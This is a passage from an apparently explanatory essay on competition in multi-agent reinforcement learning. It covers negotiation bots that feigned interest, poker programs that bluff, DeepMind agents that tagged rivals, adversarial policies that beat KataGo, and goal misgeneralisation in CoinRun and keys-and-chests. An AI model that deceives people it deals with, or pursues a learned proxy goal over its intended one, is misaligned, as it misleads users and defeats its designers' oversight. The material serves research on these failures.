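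Mike Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." His team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the experiments in which the bots' English had broken down, and it changed the method. A Facebook spokesperson gave a similar reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, saying that the researchers had not set out to study a private language.

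This episode fits the optimistic reading well. The designers had left out an incentive to write English, noticed the result and corrected it. But Reynolds (2017) reports in *Chatbots learn how to negotiate and drive a hard bargain* that a bot trained only to maximise its score negotiated slightly better than the version that kept to English. Developers who cared only about winning would have had a reason to keep the unreadable language, even though people could then no longer check how a bot had reached a deal.

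### Why a poker program bluffs

Poker provides cleaner evidence that bluffing can come from the structure of a game. In January 2017, Libratus, a program built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. Their later program Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019. Both programs bluffed, and they could not have copied bluffing from people because they worked out their basic strategies by playing against themselves, without records of human games.

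A simplified game shows why bluffing works. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, and player one has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless hand otherwise. Player one can bet 10 more chips or give up the pot. Player two, who can't see the hand, must match the bet or fold.

If player one never bluffs, player two can fold to every bet. Player one then wins the 10 chips half the time, for an average of 5. If player one bets on every hand, player two should always match the bet. Player one then gains 20 chips with a good hand and loses 10 with a bad one, which again averages 5.

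Now let player one always bet with a good hand and bet with a bad hand half the time. A third of the bets are then bluffs. Player two gains 20 chips by matching a bluff and loses 10 by matching a genuine bet, so matching earns

⅓ × 20 − ⅔ × 10 = 0

on average, the same as folding. If player two matches half the bets, player one averages 15 chips with a good hand and 0 with a bad one, or 7.5 overall. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The bluffs add 2.5 chips per hand, mainly because they give player two a reason to pay when player one's hand is good.

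After Pluribus's success, Brown told reporters that bluffing is really about mathematics, although people think of it as a distinctly human ability that depends on looking into an opponent's eyes. On his account, the program bets on a weak hand when it estimates that doing so will make the most money, and it does not treat the bet as a lie.

His account explains how a program can bluff without any goal of deceiving, but it does not make every profitable deception acceptable. Poker players know that their opponents may bluff, and at equilibrium they can't do better even if they know exactly how often their opponents do it. The people who negotiated with Facebook's agents, however, thought they were talking to other people. Lewis and colleagues also did not show that feigning interest was optimal play, since their agents had practised only against a partner that gave in easily.

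### Apples and a tagging beam

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's experiments on aggression. The researchers built a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples from a small field. Each apple earns a reward of 1 and grows back after a set time. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while but earn no reward.

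Each agent had its own network and learned from its own experience, so this was not self-play in the strict sense. Each still faced an opponent that kept learning, though. Gathering also isn't zero-sum, since both agents can do well by leaving each other alone.

After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or tagged agents stayed out long. They fired much less where apples were plentiful or tagged agents returned quickly. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further learning changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

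An agent rewarded only for apples can still gain by using the beam, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose apples grow at 0.2 per step and two peaceful agents share them equally. An agent that removes its rival for 50 steps collects an extra 50 × 0.1 = 5 apples. If aiming takes 10 steps, during which the agent collects nothing, it loses 1 apple, so the attack gains 4. Now suppose apples grow at 2 per step and an agent can pick at most 0.5 per step. It can already pick at that limit with the rival there, so removing the rival gains nothing, and the agent loses 5 apples while aiming.

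Tagging is therefore an instrumental subgoal, like locking a ramp in hide-and-seek. Its benefit comes later, when the rival has gone, so agents that gave less weight to future rewards used the beam less. When apples were very abundant, even the agents that gave future rewards the most weight did not learn to attack.

Larger networks were more aggressive than smaller ones. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of tagging a rival. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to track and hit a moving target. On this account, larger networks attacked more because they were better able to learn how, not because they had a stronger incentive.

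Some news coverage attributed motives to the agents. ScienceAlert wrote that DeepMind's AI turned "highly aggressive" when it felt it was about to lose, and HuffPost's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* presented the work as an insight into the psychology of selfish machines. In the study, "highly aggressive" refers to how often a policy fires the beam. The reward function did not penalise an agent for having fewer apples than its rival, so the agent could not lose in the sense ScienceAlert suggested.

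### The same method in Wolfpack

In the second game, Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are close. The same learning method produced more joint hunting when the designers increased either that distance or the bonus for a shared capture. Some wolves found each other before hunting together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

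Larger networks cooperated more in Wolfpack, the opposite of the result in Gathering. A wolf can chase prey without watching its partner, but a joint hunt requires coordination. In both games, extra capacity helped agents learn the more complicated strategy, which was aggressive in Gathering and cooperative in Wolfpack.

The two games can nevertheless look identical in standard game theory, which models both as the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) explains the dilemma with two suspects. If both stay silent, each serves one year in prison. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying is better for each suspect whatever the other does, but if both testify, both are worse off than if they had stayed silent.

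To find out whether their games had this structure, Leibo and colleagues paired policies that had learned to be peaceful with policies that had learned to be aggressive or to hunt alone, then averaged the rewards for each combination. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had no time alone with them. Wolfpack also produced Prisoner's Dilemmas under some settings. The effect of a larger network depended on which strategy was harder to learn, which a table of payoffs can't show.

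*Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post from Utrecht University, says "Of course it all depends on the game", though it swaps the results of the two games. The designers changed how the agents treated each other by changing how fast apples grew or how large the reward for a joint hunt was. This dependence on the game may not surprise a game theorist, but it supports the optimistic reading.

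### Harm without a new goal

A pessimist can accept all these explanations and still object that behaviour can be dangerous without coming from a new goal. A person who loses points to a bluff is no better off if the agent was only pursuing the score its designers chose. The same would be true of a language model that misleads people because it is rewarded for winning over an audience.

The Facebook results show such harm on a small scale, though it probably came more from the agent's stubbornness than from its bluffing. People averaged 5.8 points against the imitation model and 4.2 against the agent that combined reinforcement learning with planning. Most of the drop came from negotiations that ended without a deal. When people reached a deal, their average fell only from 7.6 to 7.1.

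Gathering better supports the pessimist's argument because larger networks became more aggressive without any change to the reward function or the rules. Developers who had tested only small networks would have underestimated how often a more capable agent would attack. They could reduce the attacks by making apples more plentiful, but designers outside a simulation often can't remove the scarcity that makes an attack worthwhile.

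The experiment does not establish whether tagging also became a learned goal. Leibo and colleagues measured the agents' aggression under the conditions they had trained in, so the results do not show whether an agent that had learned to attack when apples were scarce would have stopped once there were enough for everyone.

### Language models in social dilemmas

Researchers have since returned to these dilemmas with language models. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) uses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to examine whether populations of these agents tend towards cooperation or conflict under competitive pressure. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues, including Joel Leibo, raise the concern that competition could push deployed systems towards aggressive equilibria.

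*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) returns to Gathering, with language models writing the policies as computer programs. Tagging a rival still earns nothing. Apples grow back every 25 steps, and two hits remove a rival for 25 steps. The paper also uses Cleanup, in which apples grow only if agents give up time and reward to clear waste from a river. Everyone benefits from a clean river, so a selfish agent does best by leaving the work to others.

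*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses both games, with four agents in Gathering and ten in Cleanup. In its baseline system, the programs still produced behaviour typical of a social dilemma. The paper also reports cooperation, which it attributes to optimising the result for the whole group. It notes that this cooperation is not an equilibrium for individually rational agents, so an agent maximising only its own reward could still gain by ceasing to cooperate. As in the 2017 results, much of the difference came from what the designers chose to optimise.

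*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026) found, by contrast, that all the language models it tested contributed to a common fund even when every contribution was a loss. In the game, everyone may lose what they have kept if the group's contributions fall short of a target. The models played with scripted partners whose behaviour made contributing nothing the best response. Two of the models kept contributing even after the outcome was settled.

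This generosity is less aggressive than firing a beam at a rival, but it fits poorly with the idea that behaviour follows the incentives of the current game. The study evaluated existing models instead of training them on the game's payoffs, so their generosity may be a habit from earlier training or a failure to work out the best response. Further training on the payoffs could test whether it is a fixed habit, since a model following the new incentive would learn to stop contributing instead of continuing to give at a loss.

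## Go, StarCraft and sumo: how far competition carries skill

Agents playing hide-and-seek stopped developing new strategies after six, and Baker and colleagues thought there was little left to learn in that arena. There is far more to learn in Go and in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and command them in real time. Programs trained through competition have overtaken the best human players at Go, and in 2019 one reached the top league at StarCraft II. These successes are the main reason to think that self-play might be open-ended. But an agent can keep beating its predecessors forever without getting better, and a program that beats human professionals can still lose to an opponent that most amateurs would defeat.

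### Strength and cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe a game by a function f(v, w), the payoff to agent v when it plays agent w. One possible payoff is v's chance of winning minus one half. An agent that wins 70 per cent of its games against another then has a payoff of 0.2, and its opponent has −0.2. A game is symmetric and zero-sum when every pair of agents mirrors each other in this way:

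f(v, w) = −f(w, v)

In a purely transitive game, every agent has a strength s, and the payoff is the difference in strength:

f(v, w) = s(v) − s(w)

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every two-player symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the weaker ones before it, so self-play keeps improving the agent. In a purely cyclic game, each agent's losses to some opponents cancel out its wins against others, so its average payoff over all opponents is zero.

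Rock-paper-scissors has only the cyclic part. The table shows the payoff for each option on the left against each option at the top, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row of the rock-paper-scissors payoff table adds up to zero. If self-play moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, each new agent scores 1 against the one before it, but the third step returns training to where it began. No strength score s can count all three steps as gains of 1, because s(paper) − s(rock), s(scissors) − s(paper) and s(rock) − s(scissors) add up to 0.

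Most games mix the two parts. Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 90 per cent of the time, and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. Subtracting 0.5 from each win rate gives payoffs of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. An agent's strength is its average payoff against all three agents, counting 0 against itself, so A's strength is 0.1, B's is 0 and C's is −0.1. The difference in strength alone would give A a payoff of 0.2 against C. But the cycle adds 0.3 to the payoffs of A against B, B against C and C against A, so C beats A despite being the weakest of the three. Self-play that started with A would switch to C, which has a lower average payoff.

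Balduzzi and colleagues call self-play open-ended because it keeps setting the agent new objectives. This does not imply that the agent's skill never levels off, since an agent that cycles through the same strategies also gets a new objective each time it switches.

### Why Go might escape the circle

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In their proof, players can place many stones on one half of the board before the result is settled. The pattern of these stones can carry at least 1,000 bits of information, enough for each strategy to identify itself. The strategies can then follow a prearranged list of which one deliberately loses to which, and this list can include a cycle through all of them. Even noughts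 and crosses has room for a cycle of 47 strategies.

Nobody would play such strategies to win, and Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to matter less among strong players. They picture a game as a spinning top whose height is playing strength and whose width is the amount of cycling. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another, and narrow near its tip, where the better player usually wins whatever the style. They report this shape in nine real games. If it holds for Go, self-play might cycle between strategies early on but should become more dependable as the agents improve.

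Self-play also has stronger theoretical guarantees in Go than in poker. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players can see everything. In games with hidden information, it may oscillate instead and produce policies that are easy to exploit. No opponent could exploit an equilibrium policy for Go. But the proofs apply to idealised versions of self-play, and real programs have to generalise from the tiny fraction of positions they see in training.

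### What the designers supplied

The famous successes of self-play also relied on built-in knowledge. AlphaZero's designers gave it the exact rules of Go, which it needs to simulate possible moves and replies and to determine who has won. Its strategy came from self-play, but the rules let it train on an unlimited supply of games with indisputable results. Few tasks outside games have results that can be judged so clearly.

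Agents needed much more help to learn StarCraft. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an account of its StarCraft program, explains that an agent has up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before learning whether it has won. DeepMind thought a system had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Ordinary trial and error would therefore discourage it from learning how.

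The designers started AlphaStar with a policy that imitated recorded human games and already played better than 84 per cent of ranked players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report that they also rewarded some agents for following strategies taken from human games. They penalised agents whenever their choices differed from those of the imitation policy.

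DeepMind also designed the opponents. It had found that even playing against a mixture of all previous strategies did not produce strong agents, so it set up a league. Three main agents, one for each race in the game, were trained to beat every agent in the league. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents to expose their flaws, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. After 44 days, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players. Competition accounts for the rise from 84 per cent, but people designed both the starting point and the competition.

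OpenAI Five's designers likewise used shaped rewards, which give an agent credit for progress towards a win as well as for the win itself.

Agents needed help to learn simpler games as well. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" at sumo. The winner earned 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000, but both lost 1,000 in a draw, so the game was not quite zero-sum. A humanoid that moves at random cannot stand, let alone win, so the researchers first gave agents a small reward at every step for standing and staying near the centre of the ring. They gradually replaced this with the reward for winning, typically over the first 10 to 15 per cent of training.

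The humanoids went on to develop a stable fighting stance and knock opponents over with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged. None of these behaviours was rewarded directly. They came from competition, although the early reward made learning possible. To check this, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents but kept the early reward throughout training. Those agents only stood up and moved towards the centre, and they lost to the agents that had trained mostly for victory.

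The choice of opponents mattered too. Humanoids that always trained against the latest version of their opponent won an average of 25 per cent of their sumo matches against agents trained in other ways. Those that faced opponents drawn from the more recent half of training won 63 per cent. Ants did best when their opponents were drawn from the whole of training. Designers therefore shape what agents learn through competition by choosing how to set it up, which supports the optimistic reading. But these systems don't show that designers can foresee the result, since Bansal and colleagues had not planned the sidestep or the headbutt.

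### A blocker that never stands up

Training against many past versions should make an agent hard to surprise. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this on the agents that Bansal's team had released. They froze each agent, the "victim", and trained a new opponent solely to beat it. The opponent could observe the victim's behaviour but not the inside of its network. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training.

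In one game, a runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86 per cent. The adversarial blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, but the runner usually fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's observed position with a fixed, typical one. Against the ordinary blocker, the runner did worse than when it could see, losing 78 per cent of games. Against the adversarial blocker it won 99 per cent, which shows that it had been losing because of what it saw. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of the time, so a strange posture was not enough to beat the runner, and training had produced particular positions that upset it.

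The method worked less well elsewhere. In a penalty shootout, a motionless or random opponent could already beat some victims 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so a high score there means less. In humanoid sumo, where lying down loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of matches while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, it won 62 and 45 per cent of matches, less often than ordinary opponents did. The adversary also did poorly against the ants, whose simpler bodies gave it fewer joint positions to manipulate.

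Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. A runner retrained against only the adversary forgot how to play against an ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents reduced the damage, but the ordinary blocker still won 57 per cent of games, up from 48 before retraining. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first. Retraining had removed the original weakness, however, because the new adversaries had to make contact with the runner, tripping it by lying in its way.

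### Beating KataGo without playing good Go

Simulated wrestlers are not especially good at wrestling, so their failures might reflect limited skill. Limited skill would not explain failures by KataGo, a public Go program that trains by self-play much as AlphaZero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Training its network took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and it plays at a superhuman level with as few as 64 "visits" per move, roughly the number of positions it considers.

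Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass, but during training it could query a frozen copy of KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. The first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

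Repeating the attack against the patched program produced a more serious exploit. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

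Most human amateurs can beat this adversary, so KataGo, the amateurs and the adversary form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. Suppose KataGo always beats the amateur and the amateur always beats the adversary, so that both payoffs are 0.5. If the adversary's payoff against KataGo is 0.47, the cyclic part is 0.49, and KataGo is only 0.01 stronger than the amateur. One well-chosen opponent can therefore greatly upset a ranking, although the split depends on which players are included, and strength would count for far more among ordinary players.

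Wang and colleagues see this as evidence against the prediction that games become mostly transitive among highly skilled players. A defender of the spinning-top theory could reply that KataGo is still far from the tip, since a perfect player would not lose this way. That reply reconciles the theory with the result but makes it less useful, because even the best Go programs may then still be in the part of the top where cycles matter.

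Self-play was poorly suited to finding the flaw, because a copy of KataGo also fails to recognise when a ring is vulnerable and so cannot exploit it. A separately trained agent rewarded only for beating that one policy did not need to play well in general, so it could train entirely on strange positions.

A Go expert on the team also learned the attack from the adversary's game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

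### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. But after further training against the improved networks, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

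Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. They attacked newer versions of KataGo that had continued this special training. They also put a KataGo network through nine rounds in which an adversary learned a new attack and the network learned to resist it. Finally, they built a program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's usual design caused the weakness by judging groups of stones too locally.

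| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions, December 2023 network | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Special positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
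| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which did not use a ring, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then could not capture one back because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network received a signal marking the moves the rule forbids.

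The nine rounds resembled an autocurriculum in which one side specialised in finding flaws. At 256 visits, each new defender soon won more than 95 per cent of games against the adversary it trained with. But an adversary could beat it again by making small changes to the ring that make little difference to a human player. The defence helped somewhat, since the separately trained adversary won only 4 per cent of games once the defender searched more deeply. However, that adversary had used less than 5 per cent of the defender's training compute, and Tseng and colleagues found no defence that withstood every new attack.

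In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. This suggests that training KataGo on a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually make it secure, or at least make exploiting it take too much computing to be practical. The researchers ruled out the type of network as the main cause of the weakness. They consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning gives an agent little reason to explore. They suggest training with a more diverse population of opponents, or letting a program keep learning while others try to exploit it.

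AlphaStar's league was a population of this kind. Its exploiters became less successful as training went on, which suggests that the main agents had become harder to exploit. But AlphaStar played its public matches anonymously, so opponents had no chance to study it over repeated games, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the matches did not directly measure how exploitable it was.

Interest in self-play has since moved towards language models. *Reinforcement Learning* cites work from 2024 and 2025 that trains them through self-play, but the convergence proof does not apply to games less orderly than Go.

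### Strong, narrow and not necessarily safe

Perfect play sets a ceiling in any finite game. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so neither can learn anything more from the other. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so its ceiling is far out of reach, and the KataGo results show no sign that strength in ordinary play had stopped growing. The May 2024 network was stronger than the one from December 2023, but it too lost most of its games to a new version of an attack that KataGo's developers had known about since 2022. Simple self-play can keep raising average performance for a very long time without fixing weaknesses that an unusual opponent would expose. A language model that generates its own tasks has no single set of rules to master, but it could still be left with such weaknesses.

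KataGo failed to recognise a danger in Go that a novice can learn to avoid in minutes, so there is little reason to expect its skill to extend to unrelated tasks. This counts against the idea that general competence will emerge from competition in one game. Some skills do carry over to similar tasks. Balance is already a large part of sumo, and when Bansal and colleagues exposed a sumo agent to simulated wind, it stayed upright for an average of 372 steps at the weakest force, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. At the strongest force, the averages were 123 and 95.

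Wang and colleagues warn that a hidden flaw like KataGo's, though narrow, could be disastrous in automated trading or self-driving vehicles. People had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. An operator watching KataGo's own win estimates would have seen near-certain victory until it was too late to intervene.

None of these failures involved a new goal. KataGo lost because it misjudged positions, and nothing in its play suggests a goal other than winning. Pessimists therefore can't use its losses as evidence that competition instils dangerous aims. But the results weaken the optimists' assumption that designers can correct a behaviour once they know about it. Although a simple rule stopped the passing trick completely, about 17 months of retraining had not removed the weakness to rings by May 2024.

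An agent also doesn't need broad competence to act against someone's interests. The hiders had learned nothing beyond their small arena, but they still trapped the seekers in a corner.

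## Agents that collect too many keys: a learned goal that differs from the reward

Hiders locked ramps and apple gatherers tagged rivals in games that rewarded these actions, so nobody could tell whether the agents would have continued after the reward stopped. Researchers have tested for such persistence mainly in small mazes and platform games, most with a single agent and no competition.

### A coin at the end of the level

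In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and none for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. After 200 million time steps, the agents reached the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place in each level. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

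The CoinRun agents were rewarded for exactly what the designers wanted, and they received little reward once the coin had moved, so this was not an exploit like the claw held in front of the camera. During training, moving right and getting the coin had led to the same score on every level, and moving right was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues tested another possibility, that the agents were heading for the wall, by making the wall permeable. Agents reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which suggests the wall was not their goal. The value function, however, predicted the most reward for positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

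*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the game CoinRun to illustrate how an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correctly specified reward. The experiment establishes this, but putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. This limits what CoinRun can support, because the wrong goal was easy to prevent once the designers knew which coincidence to remove from the training levels.

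A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports an agent that learned to go for the coin after training only on levels with the coin at the right. It kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward there. Langosco's agents never saw the new levels before the test, so the two results are compatible.

### Spare keys

The keys-and-chests game is closer to the worry about self-play, because the agents came to pursue something that had been a means to the reward. An agent moves through a maze and picks up keys, each of which opens one chest. It earns reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

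An agent can't open more chests than it has keys, or more than the maze contains. The table uses invented numbers in the same proportions as the experiment.

| Keys collected | Chests it can open in training (5 keys, 10 chests) | Chests it can open in the test (10 keys, 5 chests) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | – | 5 |
| 10 | – | 5 |

In training, each key lets the agent open one more chest, so an agent that collects as many keys as possible and visits chests along the way scores as well as one that pursues only chests. In the test, any keys after the fifth are useless, but the agents still made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest.

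With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 50 steps reduces the value of the last chest by only about 5 per cent. But the agents occasionally lost more. The game displays an agent's collected keys in a corner of the screen, and some agents spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those keys while chests remained unopened.

Keys may have been easier to learn about than chests because an agent comes across them earlier and more often on the way to a reward. Collecting them began as an instrumental subgoal, but the agents kept doing it when it no longer helped, so by the behavioural standard it had become a learned goal.

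In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built their own version of the task, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. Agents trained on randomly drawn mazes again learned the wrong goal, even when a small share of the training mazes had more keys than chests.

### Following the wrong leader

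In one experiment, the agent learned its misplaced goal from another agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated 3D world in which an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes at random. It earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it shared the world with an expert bot that always took the correct route but could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot, and in the paper's accompanying videos it does about as well as the expert.

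The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed it anyway and scored worse than it would have by moving at random. It was still good at moving around and keeping up with its partner, but following this partner led to penalties.

Researchers constructed most of the known examples of goal misgeneralisation to demonstrate the effect, which makes it hard to judge how common it is. The follower is an exception, because according to DeepMind (2022) it came out of earlier work on how agents learn from one another and nobody designed it. In the LessWrong discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, someone replying from memory said that researchers did not have to try to produce this case. A commenter there still doubted that, in most situations, agents would stay so competent while pursuing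 the wrong goal.

### Why the reward doesn't settle the goal

Training adjusts a policy only through the rewards it earns in the situations it meets. If two goals lead to the same actions in all of those situations, they earn the same reward, so training can't select between them. If the actions differ only rarely, training selects only weakly for the right goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this precise. Let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals come apart, and let *d* be the average reward an agent loses on those levels by pursuing the wrong one. Its average loss over all of training is

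α × *d*

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the learned goal and the reward favour different behaviour in one level in a thousand, and following the learned goal there loses half the possible score. The average loss is 0.0005. Training never finds a perfect policy, so it may well stop when the average score is still more than 0.0005 below the maximum, leaving the wrong goal in place. The researchers prove only that this can happen.

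In experiments with the keys-and-chests game, agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept pursuing the wrong goal unless at least about 10 per cent of those levels had spare keys. In another game, a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, and having the cheese elsewhere in 1 per cent of levels was enough to prevent the problem, so a percentage that works in one game may not be enough in another.

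When two goals earn the same reward in training, the network and the training method determine which one the agent learns, and designers may struggle to predict the result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in their own mazes, although both teams used networks of the same broad type.

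### What survives further training

Brown and Young also examined what happens to an old goal when an agent gets a new one. They trained 12 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. They then trained copies of each agent to reach one of eight objects, which gave 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Afterwards, they put all the agents in mazes with pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had not appeared in training, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

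Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes absent from the second stage. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an agent gives each colour and each shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. In this model, training raises the values of the target's colour and shape until their sum is high enough.

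In a simplified version, colours and shapes are equally easy to learn, every value starts at 0 and training stops when the target is worth 4. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next target is a black cross, it is already worth 2 because of its shape, so training raises cross only to 3 and black only to 1, while red stays at 2. In a maze with a red ring and a black ring, the agent should prefer the red one, although its latest training rewarded it for reaching something black. If the first target had been a blue ring, black would have risen to 2. An existing preference can therefore stop a new one from forming fully.

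The essay *Multi-agent safety* argued that a little extra training would not remove a motive that competition had reinforced many times. Brown and Young's result provides some experimental support, since the old preferences survived a second training stage that was as long as the first. However, the old target was absent from the second stage in these runs, so the agent was never penalized for pursuing it, and the experiment provides little evidence about training that punishes the old goal. The researchers also trained each agent only once, with one type of network, and a version of their model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

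### Goals or habits

The word "goal" may overstate what these agents learned. An agent that runs right does not need to represent a destination, because a rule such as "press right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce the same behaviour. The agents that tried to reach the keys on the inventory display may simply have been steering towards anything that looked like a key.

Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by defining goal misgeneralisation through behaviour, so that an agent can have a wrong goal without anything like a desire. Langosco and colleagues propose distinguishing goals from habits by calculating how probable a route through a grid is under each of two explanations. In the first, an agent is heading for a particular square but makes some random mistakes. In the second, a simple device responds in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it, such as a wall or an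 empty square.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. For routes that went directly to the wrong square, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced them. For routes that wandered at random until they reached a familiar path, the probability was about 0.07. But they generated the routes with simple rules, to imitate different kinds of failure. The test therefore shows that the method can tell such routes apart, but not that their CoinRun agents had goals. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. They add that the method does not naturally fit systems of several agents, which makes it hard to apply to self-play.

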